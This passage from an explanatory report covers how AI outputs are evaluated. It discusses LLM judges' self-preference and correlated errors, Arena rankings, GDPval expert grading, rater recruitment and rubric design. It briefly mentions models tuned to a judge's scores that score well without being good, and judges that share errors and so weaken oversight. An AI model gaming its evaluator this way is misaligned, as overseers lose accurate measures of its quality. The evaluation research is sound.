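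Stopping models from judging their own answers may not be enough, because the bias can extend to other models in the same family. In the medical study, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although this average includes the judge's own answer. For *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score each other's captions. After adjusting for how generously each model scored and how good its captions were, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions and that some related models favoured each other's. They suspect that shared components and training data are responsible. A judge from an unrelated family is safer, and if none is available, the evaluator can at least report each judge's ranking separately.

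Changing the prompt helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues asked four strongly biased judges to pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

### Is self-preference an artefact?

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models could recognise their own text, and that those better at recognising it favoured it more. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to uncertainty rather than real favouritism, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. A judge that can't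 tell which answer to a hard question is right will sometimes choose its own wrong answer, just as it will sometimes choose another model's.

Uncertainty could explain the Qwen models' small biases in the medical study. The other judges put the Qwen answers near the bottom, so a judge that was partly guessing would tend to place them higher. But GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 moved their answers up, whereas guessing would have moved them down towards the middle.

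Chae and colleagues tested LLM judges for self-preference using sets of story elements instead of prose. Ten models each chose 20 elements from a list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. All ten then scored the resulting sets on a 7-point scale for originality, coherence and two other qualities. Seven models gave their own sets higher average scores. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar marks. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points. With all ten judges included, a statistical model that allowed each judge its own bias also showed no significant average effect, though the bias varied widely between judges.

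So self-preference can disappear when there is no writing to judge. Judges that read prose may still prefer their own answers, because they may be responding to the wording and layout. The result also shows that comparing a judge's raw scores for its own outputs and for others' is nearly useless without adjusting for quality.

Authorship labels had a much clearer effect. Chae and colleagues took pairs of sets that a judge had scored about equally, then told the judge that a set was either its own selection or another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and all ten judges showed this gap. True authorship made almost no difference. Six judges scored sets higher when they were labelled as the judge's own, and lower when they were labelled as another model's, than when they were unlabelled. In a second test with research proposals, the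 "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1.

Ansari and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When they showed judges the real model names, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A model may not recognize a name such as "GPT-5.6 Terra" as its own, which would reconcile the two results, but neither study tested this. Hiding authorship is easy and worth doing, especially in systems where a model grades and revises its own drafts, but it won't remove a bias triggered by the text itself.

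### Work that is hard to judge

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so a weaker model can sometimes grade a stronger one. This advantage shrinks when there is no reference answer, because the judge has to work out what a correct answer would look like.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha et al., 2026) studied this with tool calling, in which an AI agent turns a request into a series of calls, or commands, to other software. Each of its 3,808 synthetic tasks has a known correct series of calls. A program compared the agent's calls with the correct ones and scored the choice of tools, the arguments, the order and how much of the request they covered. Six LLM judges scored the same attempts on the same four points, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. A judge's alignment is 100% minus the average gap between its scores and the program's. To make a task harder, the researchers made the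 request vaguer and left the correct calls unchanged.

For every agent and every judge, alignment fell as tasks got harder. When the small model SmolLM3-3B made the calls and the judges saw no reference, alignment dropped from 85–87% on easy tasks to 69–73% on hard ones. When Llama 3.3 70B made the calls, it dropped from about 95% to 84%. On hard tasks, the judges were within about four points of each other for any given agent, even though they ranged from an open model with 20 billion parameters to GPT-5.4.

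Part of the drop in alignment on hard tasks comes from the way the test works, rather than from a limit on what any judge can do. A judge that gave full marks to everything would have an alignment equal to the agent's average score. The prompt without a reference made full marks the default, and agents made more mistakes on hard tasks, so a lenient judge's alignment was bound to fall. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, average alignment on SmolLM3-3B's hard tasks rose from 70.6% to 76.2%. It rose by at most a point for the three strongest agents. The judges did miss errors, but the prompt made the problem look considerably worse for weak agents.

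The hard tasks here have vague requests, which may no longer determine which calls are correct, so a judge that fails on them doesn't necessarily lack ability. On a sample of 120 hard tasks, a human annotator agreed with the program's scores about 93% of the time, so these reference scores are reasonable, though not perfect.

The judges' agreement with each other was misleading. They gave the same score 93% of the time without a reference, compared with 79% with one. They agreed more without a reference because they all gave full marks more often.

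Providing a reference answer raised the alignment of all six judges on SmolLM3-3B's hard tasks to between 73% and 78%. But averaged over all tasks and agents, it lowered the alignment of GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. Verma and colleagues think that these two judges followed the reference too closely and penalised correct calls made in a different order. However, Gemini's alignment on medium and hard tasks was the same with the reference for an unrelated task as with the correct one, so the mere presence of a reference may have changed how it marked. Turning on the built-in reasoning of another judge, QwQ-32B, never changed its alignment by more than 0.3 points.

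Research agents are harder still to judge. They search the web, read sources and write long reports, so a mistake can occur at any of many steps. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) inserted one known error into each of a set of real agent runs, for instance by leaving out a piece of evidence. Two annotators confirmed that the altered version contained the error and that the original didn't. A judge then scored the two versions separately, and succeeded only if the original scored higher.

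The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of errors in reasoning, 54.5% of errors in tool use and 47.5% of errors in the final report. Chance isn't 50% here, because a tie counts as a failure. A judge that gave every version the same score would get 0%, and Qwen3-32B got 0% on reasoning errors. The judges probably often missed the error and scored both versions the same, rather than preferring the flawed one. Stronger models have come out since the newest judges tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current judges may well do better.

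Judges did much better when they assessed work piece by piece. GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37% to 56% when it judged individual steps instead of the whole run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on errors in reports rose from 33% to 57% when it judged one passage at a time. Some faults, such as a report drifting off topic, were easier to see in the whole, so a careful evaluator would judge both the parts and the whole. Wang and colleagues also found that judges did worse when they had to tell the sound version apart from several flawed ones, which is a problem for anyone who generates many outputs and uses a judge to choose the best.

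A judge may also be weaker in some languages than in others, but the evidence is limited. Wang and colleagues kept only English text, Chae and colleagues worked only in English, and Yang and colleagues worked mostly in English. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a panel of LLM judges to check product listings in four languages. The panel's accuracy was 94.0% in French, 94.7% in Spanish, 95.3% in German and 96.4% in Italian. But these are all major European languages in Latin script, and Scarinci and colleagues caution that separate validation is needed for other scripts and for languages that models handle less well.

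### Judges that share their mistakes

A common response to an unreliable judge is to add more judges and take a majority vote. On yes-or-no questions, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows, provided each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. But the errors are unlikely to be independent when the models learned from much of the same text.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges fall short of it. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority verdict counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how strongly each pair of judges' errors were correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two judges are always wrong on the same items, and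 0 means that their errors are unrelated. The number of effective votes in a panel of $k$ judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\rho}}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation over all pairs of judges. It was 0.391, so nine judges give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. At the same correlation, three judges give about 1.7 votes and five give about 1.95. Even an unlimited supply of such judges could never provide more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

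To see how much this lowers accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that made errors at the same rates as the real ones but independently of each other. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others. Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on a task of choosing the likelier of two explanations (AlphaNLI), and on RewardBench's pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

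| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI sentence pairs | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panels fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction, and the best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tests. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the first 1,000 items, but 9% of those unanimous labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent.

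Better ways of combining the votes barely helped, and no weighting can catch an error that every judge misses. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy, and also the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction. Weighting judges by how their errors correlated closed 21% on RewardBench, but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

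Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437, only slightly above the average of 0.389 for models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

The similarity extends beyond judging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, as Kohli recounts, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that LLM judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Self-preference therefore looks like one case of a wider problem, in which a judge overlooks errors it would have made itself.

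Many of Kohli's sentence pairs have no clear answer, which makes them an awkward test. If 45 people out of 100 chose one label and 40 chose another, nine models that choose the second label have arguably made no mistake, but the calculation counts nine errors. Ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, though, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

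Kohli estimates that panels of people have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same material, about twice as many as the models. This comparison probably overstates how independent people are. Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item from the pool of a hundred, rather than following individual raters. The majority of that same pool also defined the correct answer, so people could hardly ever be wrong together in the way models could. People may well be more independent than models, but how much more is uncertain.

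Scarinci and colleagues gained much more from a panel whose judges were barely more independent. They combined seven models with three prompts each to make 21 judges. Each judge checked whether the text of 12,726 synthetic product listings supported a stated attribute, contradicted it or left it open. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the panel had 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, effective votes. Yet its majority was right on 95.2% of listings, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average one. All 267,246 judgements together cost $290.50.

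Part of the panel's lead comes from the way Scarinci and colleagues made the reference labels. The software that generated the listings also gave each one a label. If the panel's majority agreed with that label, the researchers accepted it without further review, which settled 88.9% of the listings. An expert decided the rest. The panel was therefore always scored as correct when it matched the generated label, and any single judge that disagreed was scored as wrong. An audit of 400 accepted labels suggests that a little over 2% were incorrect. Allowing for this, the panel's true accuracy is nearer 93%, and its lead over the best judge is probably smaller than three points.

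The panel may still have been useful, because an evaluator can't identify the best single judge without human labels, and a panel is a safer choice than a judge picked at random. Varying the models helped more than varying the prompts. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. Nine judges built on three models reached 93.7%, which was already most of the panel's benefit.

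Some mistakes remained after all 21 judges had voted. One listing for a wall clock didn't mention an alarm, and the panel accepted the statement that the clock had none, when it should have ruled that the text was inconclusive. Unanimous verdicts were much more accurate here than in Kohli's tests, and an expert who checked 100 of them found no errors, so the reliability of a unanimous panel evidently depends on the task.

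On harder tasks, a panel of LLM judges may do no better than its best member. In *AgentJudgeBench*, the six judges together reached 79.5% alignment on hard tasks without a reference, while the best single judge reached 79.8%.

Shared mistakes become more serious once developers use a judge's scores to train or select models. A model tuned to a judge's scores can score well without being good, and other judges that make the same mistakes won't catch it. An evaluator can check for shared mistakes with the human-labelled sample used to validate the judges, by finding which items each judge got wrong and putting the average correlation between the judges' errors into the formula. Kohli's estimates stabilised at about 200 items, so this check may need a larger sample than the 50 to 100 items that are enough to accept or reject a single judge.

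## Choosing and organising human raters

Every check on an LLM judge depends on human verdicts, so an evaluator has to choose raters before testing the model. The usual candidates are crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online; ordinary users, who vote on answers to their own questions; and experts in the output's subject.

| | Crowdworkers | Ordinary users | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can judge | Fluency, obvious errors, whether an answer follows plain instructions | Whether an answer suits the person who asked | Whether specialist work is correct and fit to use |
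| Cost | Roughly $12 an hour and up | Almost nothing per vote | Often $50 to $300 an hour |
| Supply | Hundreds within days | Potentially millions of votes | Few in each specialism |
| Usual failings | Miss specialist faults, rush, or pass the work to a chatbot | Reward style and reputation | Disagree with each other, and cost too much to ask often |

The same person can belong to different groups for different tasks. For example, a nurse is an expert when rating a discharge note but a layperson when rating a commercial lease.

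### What non-experts miss

Crowdworkers can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, as the SummEval panels showed. They can also miss a behaviour they were explicitly asked to find. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in emotional support. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers looked for three behaviours in the replies: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's view of what happened and who was to blame.

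Two clinically trained raters marked 60 of the replies. Ninety-four US adults from the crowdwork site Prolific marked those 60 and 30 more, with about three people on each reply.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found by both experts that the lay majority also found | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Cases ruled out by both experts that the lay majority also ruled out | 59% | 80% | 86% |
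| Reliability of a single lay rater (1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Weighted kappa between the two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa, lay average against expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Weighted kappa, two LLM judges against expert average | 0.67 and 0.72 | 0.71 and 0.65 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

The lay majority found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. With so few instances, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. These 30 were presumably the clearest cases, since the experts often disagreed about endorsement themselves. Their kappa was 0.40, which is too low to treat the judgments of two trained people as definitive.

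Adding more lay raters would help with consistency. If a single rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Averaging the scores of lay raters would bring consistency to about 0.7 with six raters for soothing and 27 for endorsement. But a consistent average could still be wrong if most lay raters miss the same things. Majority votes do help lay raters in tasks such as fact-checking, where different people catch different errors.

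The LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, matched the experts more closely than the lay raters did on all three behaviours. Bavaresco and colleagues had found that older models' ratings were closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts, so the newer models may be better, or the detailed rubric may have helped them.

The lay raters also scored replies from the friend and therapist personas as almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Across the full set of nearly 9,000 replies, the friend endorsed the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist. I would not call the helpfulness ratings mistaken, because agreeing with someone who has been treated badly can be the right response. But an evaluator who asked only about helpfulness would miss this difference between the personas.

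### Ratings follow expectations

Ordinary users have a clear advantage over hired raters because they know what they wanted, but they also arrive with opinions about the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page describing the model. The description was accurate for a third of them, described a better model for another third, and described a worse one for the rest.

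Before using the model, people who had read a flattering description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. This gap narrowed after they used the model but didn't close. The quality of their finished work depended on which model they actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

The paper's stronger claim, that output quality has no bearing on how people's impressions change, is less convincing. Task performance did not predict the change in ratings, whereas meeting expectations did, with standardised effects of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two rating scales. But GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with human scores, so noise could easily have hidden a real link. People who expected good work and got it also had no reason to change their rating. The effect of the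 description itself doesn't depend on GPT-5's scores, and it is enough to show that satisfaction surveys for a famous model and an obscure one aren't comparable.

Hiding the model's name is the obvious remedy. It is also how the best-known system of user voting works.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, which began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, is a public website where users rate models by pairwise comparison, using their own prompts. Two anonymous models answer each prompt, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names.

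Arena can't simply rank models by how often they win, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a rating $R$ and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Software then finds the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most likely. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of the time. Telling apart two models separated by 10 points would take nearly 5,000 direct votes, so the order of neighbouring models in the ranking often means very little.

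The formula also puts every model on a single scale, so if lawyers prefer model A and programmers prefer model B, the overall rating depends on how many of each happen to vote. Nobody screens the voters or checks whether they can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and many people ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win votes, so Arena introduced a statistical adjustment for length and formatting in 2024. The adjustment helps with style, but it doesn't correct for false statements that voters miss. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) raised the concern that a few hundred dishonest votes could move a model up the ranking.

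The most serious criticism was about how Arena treated the companies it ranked. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose above GPT-4o on the site, but the version on Arena differed from the one Meta had released to the public. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reported that a few large developers could test many private variants of a model and make public only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private variants before the release of Llama 4.

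If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and each measured rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average, through luck alone.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models to users far more often than others. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights received 29.7% between them. Unequal sampling doesn't by itself bias a Bradley–Terry rating, but it makes the rarely shown models' ratings less certain. The larger advantage comes from the data, because a developer that sees more of Arena's prompts and votes can train its models to please Arena's voters. In the researchers' experiments, even limited extra data raised performance on Arena-style prompts by up to 112% in relative terms.

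Arena disputed several of the paper's figures, including the share of open models. It said that any developer could submit models for testing, that private testing helped developers learn what people liked, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use would make no sense. It also argued that new votes after a model's release would correct a lucky score. They would, but they won't remove the benefit of having tried 27 styles and released the one that voters liked best.

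Arena tightened its policies after the Llama 4 episode and said it would change its sampling. It later made the style-adjusted ranking the default. It became a company in April 2025, and in January 2026 it took its present name and was valued at about $1.7 billion. It now sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks, so outsiders have more reason to want the raw votes.

Arena remains a good way to find out which of two models people prefer for everyday requests. It is much less informative about professional work, which requires a different kind of rater.

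### GDPval and expert grading

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest example of expert grading so far. OpenAI's benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each task is based on real work such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering drawing. The task writers needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview and a background check, complete training and pass a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants were accepted.

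For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, other experts from the same occupation graded the work. Each expert saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human professional and the others by models. They ranked the pieces and justified the ranking in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. This grading takes about 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year. At the median wages that Patwardhan and colleagues used, it would cost more than $90,000 per model, and they note that people with this much experience would probably charge more.

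Despite this care, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 66% of the time. The two figures are comparable because each measures how well a single verdict matches a single expert's. But both make agreement look stronger than it is. A win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Even in the most favourable case, with no ties and an even split between wins and losses, the two figures would correspond to kappas of only about 0.42 and 0.31. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa a poor fit for ordered scores, though weighted kappa is designed for them.

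When other experts re-rated GDPval tasks where GPT-5 had lost to the human professional, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings, so individual verdicts on this kind of work are evidently unreliable. An average over nearly 2,000 verdicts is much steadier, which is why GDPval can be used to rank models but not to decide whether one particular spreadsheet was better than another.

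Blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the content, so an expert could notice GPT's dashes or Claude's tendency to write in the first person. Grok's outputs sometimes included the name "Grok".

Presentation may have swayed the experts too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text but 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides, and suggests that the graders responded to the look of the files. Different occupations produce different kinds of file, which could explain some of this, but not why GPT-5 beat Claude on plain text (22% to 14%) and lost to it on spreadsheets (36% to 45%), since both models did the same tasks. Claude's better formatting probably did win it votes. Whether that is a bias is debatable, because a client would also prefer the tidier spreadsheet,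 but an evaluator who cares mainly about correctness should ask graders to judge it separately.

Grading has changed a lot since the first GDPval results, in which the best model matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI then reported no GDPval figure for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's test results.

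The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on the same 220 tasks without human graders. At first a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the outputs, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes. By late 2026, a panel of models had replaced it, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the test outside the company's main index. GDPval-AA compares models with each other, so its ratings show which model is ahead but not whether any of them matches a professional. Patwardhan and colleagues had warned that their own automated grader could not fully replace experts. To interpret a score labelled "GDPval", a reader therefore needs to know which kind of grading produced it.

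### Running a panel of raters

Screening should test whether people can grade, which is a different skill from doing the job. Candidates can be given a short paid trial in which they review several outputs with known faults, because a CV that lists contract drafting doesn't show whether someone can find the faults in a contract. For crowdworkers, filtering on past work is a cheap first step. *Rating the Pitch* accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 98% and more than 100 earlier studies, and paid them $12.50 an hour.

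Good instructions cover whether a correct but poorly presented report should be preferred to a well-presented one with an error, when raters may call a tie, and what they should do if they aren't qualified to judge an output. Chi and colleagues split each question in two, asking first whether a behaviour was present and only then how strong it was on a scale of 1 to 4. This shows whether raters missed a behaviour or noticed it but disagreed about its strength. Written justifications take longer to collect but are useful later. The GDPval team used theirs to work out why models lost, and found that the most common reason was failure to follow instructions.

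The next step is to calibrate the raters. They all judge the same small batch independently, compare their verdicts, and discuss the outputs on which they differed. The evaluator then rewrites the unclear instructions and tries again on a fresh batch, because agreement on outputs the raters have already discussed doesn't show that they would agree on new ones. Two or three rounds are often enough to show whether agreement is still rising. It may level off well short of perfect, as it did for the education specialists who worked with Globerson and colleagues, and further rounds might then only teach the raters to repeat one person's taste. During the real work, the evaluator can mix in a few outputs with settled verdicts, without telling the raters, to identify those who drift or tire.

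Raters should see the outputs in random order, without knowing which model wrote them, the LLM judge's verdict, or which result the evaluator hopes for. Style can still give a model away, so it helps to ask raters at the end to guess the source. Chi and colleagues did something similar with their three personas, and people named the right one 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. If raters guess the model that often, the evaluator should treat the study as only partly blind.

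A minimum grading time is usually safer than a maximum. Experts who graded a GDPval task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, so a 30-minute limit would have led them to judge the formatting rather than the substance. The evaluator can look into anyone who finishes far faster than the rest. Paying by the hour, with a sensible cap, removes the incentive to rush that paying per item creates.

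A newer problem is that some raters ask a chatbot for the verdict. This does more damage than ordinary carelessness because it makes LLM judges seem to agree with people when they are agreeing with another model. To catch it, *Rating the Pitch* gave each task page a button that only browser agents could see, and hidden keywords that would show up in the conversation log if software had read the page. The study also checked for automated browsers and included three attention questions. The researchers reviewed every submission by hand, without knowing which description each person had seen, and replaced ten participants.

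These traps catch software that reads the page, but not a rater who photographs the screen and asks a chatbot on their phone. Requiring raters to point to the exact passage that decided their verdict makes this less convenient, though a chatbot can pick out a passage too. An evaluator can also have popular chatbots judge the same outputs and look for raters who match one of them suspiciously often, especially on its mistakes. Companies that employ expert raters often install monitoring software instead, which is more effective but more intrusive.

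Some disagreements will remain. A two-way verdict needs a third rating only when the first two differ. If two raters agree on 71% of outputs, this takes an average of 2.29 ratings per output instead of three and gives the same majority verdict. When one rater may have missed an error, a short discussion or a senior reviewer is better than a vote, because the rater in the minority may be the only one who saw it. If experts still disagree after discussing an output, it may have no correct label, and forcing one would make every later judge look worse than it is.

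### The market for expert raters

AI companies now buy expert judgement on a large scale, mostly through intermediaries, for training as well as evaluation. The best-known intermediary is Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment platform. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. That is two to three hours' work at the $50 to $60 an hour offered in *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a Mercor advertisement for people with two or three years' experience or a recent degree.

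Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that Mercor's value doubled between October 2025 and November 2026, and that its co-chief executive put annualised revenue above $2 billion in June. If Mercor pays contractors $4 million every day, they receive about $1.5 billion a year, which suggests that customers pay at least a third more than the raters get.

Pay varies widely for what looks like the same work. The job site AITraining.jobs tracks adverts from many platforms. On 4 December 2026, its *The AI Training Rate Card* showed rates for law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. In a typical category, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst. These are advertised rates for US residents, and actual earnings may differ. An evaluator who buys "expert ratings" from an intermediary should still ask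 what the experts are paid, because the same label could cover very different people.

bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with side jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some will be excellent raters, but few will have as much experience as the average GDPval expert, who has 14 years in the occupation, unless the buyer requires it.

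Working conditions can affect the ratings as well as the workers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes Katya, a pseudonym, who had lost her content marketing work to AI. An AI interviewer questioned her for Mercor, and she agreed to a background check and monitoring software. Her first project was writing model answers and detailed criteria for chatbots, and nobody told her the client's name. The project stopped after two days, and a few days later a manager announced that it was cancelled.

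Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed. The job was to rate real conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. After losing the first project so abruptly, she worked until she had to sleep.

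This is one person's account, and Katya also said the work was interesting and well paid. Even so, an evaluator should worry about verdicts from someone who is exhausted, has had no time to calibrate, and doesn't know what the ratings are for. Projects that start and stop without warning also disperse the trained raters that a later evaluation would need. Stable hours and a guaranteed minimum of work would cost more, but would let evaluators keep the same raters from one model to the next.

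### Occupations that nobody tests

Paying experts well doesn't guarantee that anyone evaluates their field. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches the prompts in 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 work tasks. An LLM judge did the matching, and human experts checked part of it. Only 208 occupations have a task with at least five matching prompts, and only 924 tasks, about 5%, have that many. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage.

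Mercor sells evaluations, so it benefits if people believe that too few exist. It does acknowledge the main weakness of its count, that any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is. Its selection rules also make coverage look lower. Mercor left out benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, limited the number in each group of occupations, and required tasks in which a model does the work rather than answering questions about it. A test of health advice such as HealthBench would not qualify, which may help explain why the map covers only 12 of 89 occupations among healthcare practitioners. The list of occupations also includes much physical work that a language model can't do.

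The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much evaluation is missing. The uneven coverage within office work is stronger evidence of a gap. The map covers 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 21 of 51 in office and administrative support. Lawyers' tasks have plenty of prompts, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks have almost none, although AI could affect the secretaries' and clerks' work just as much. Benchmark makers seem to have started with the occupations with the largest total wages. Someone who wants to evaluate a model for court clerks will probably have to find clerks, write the tasks with them and train them as raters.

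## Turning expert judgement into rubrics

If a court clerk writes a rubric listing what any good order must contain, an LLM judge can use it to grade thousands of draft orders. The clerk's verdict on a single draft can't be reused this way, and GDPval's experts spend their time on judgements of that kind, comparing individual outputs. A rubric still has to cover what matters, and the judge has to apply it correctly.

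### Writing and testing a rubric

The expert starts with a real task and several outputs of varying quality, and notes what separates the good outputs from the bad. Each difference becomes a criterion that a judge can mark as met or not met. The criterion should contain the facts the judge needs. For example, "gives the appeal deadline as 28 days" is better than "gives the correct appeal deadline" because the judge doesn't have to look up the deadline.

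Each criterion should also cover only one requirement. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) studied criteria that bundle several requirements in HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. They split each bundle into separate criteria that shared its points, then had the same judge regrade the same answers. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points out of 100, because meeting one requirement no longer earned full credit. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 19 points, because partial answers now earned some credit. The ranking of six models didn't change, so bundling matters mainly when someone relies on the score itself. Experts sometimes do mean "at least one", but they should choose it deliberately.

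The next step is to set the weights. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tests whether AI agents can search the medical literature and reach the same conclusions as recent Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many studies. The table applies the benchmark's criteria and weights to an invented answer.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the direction of the treatment's effect | +3 | Yes |
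| Gives its size, consistent with the review | +2 | Yes |
| Rates the certainty of the evidence within one level of the review | +2 | Yes |
| Uses wording that matches that certainty | +1 | No |
| Gives a reason for the reduced certainty | +1 | No |
| Cites at least two relevant sources found in the search | +2 | Yes |
| Reports harms correctly | +1 | Yes |
| Cites a source that is invented or that the agent never retrieved | −6 | Yes |
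| Recommends a treatment for a particular patient | −3 | No |

The answer earns 10 of the 12 available points but loses 6 for the invented source, so it scores 4/12, or 0.33, instead of 0.83. Scores can't go below zero, so further faults don't change the score of an answer that has already reached zero.

Heavy weights also magnify marking errors. When Gumus had a second LLM judge mark the same answers, the two judges agreed on 94% of decisions. But most of their disagreement was over one four-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source, and that disagreement changed the ranking of the agents. A criterion should therefore carry a large weight only if judges can mark it reliably. The six-point penalty for invented sources is safer, because software applies it by comparing the citations with the agent's search record.

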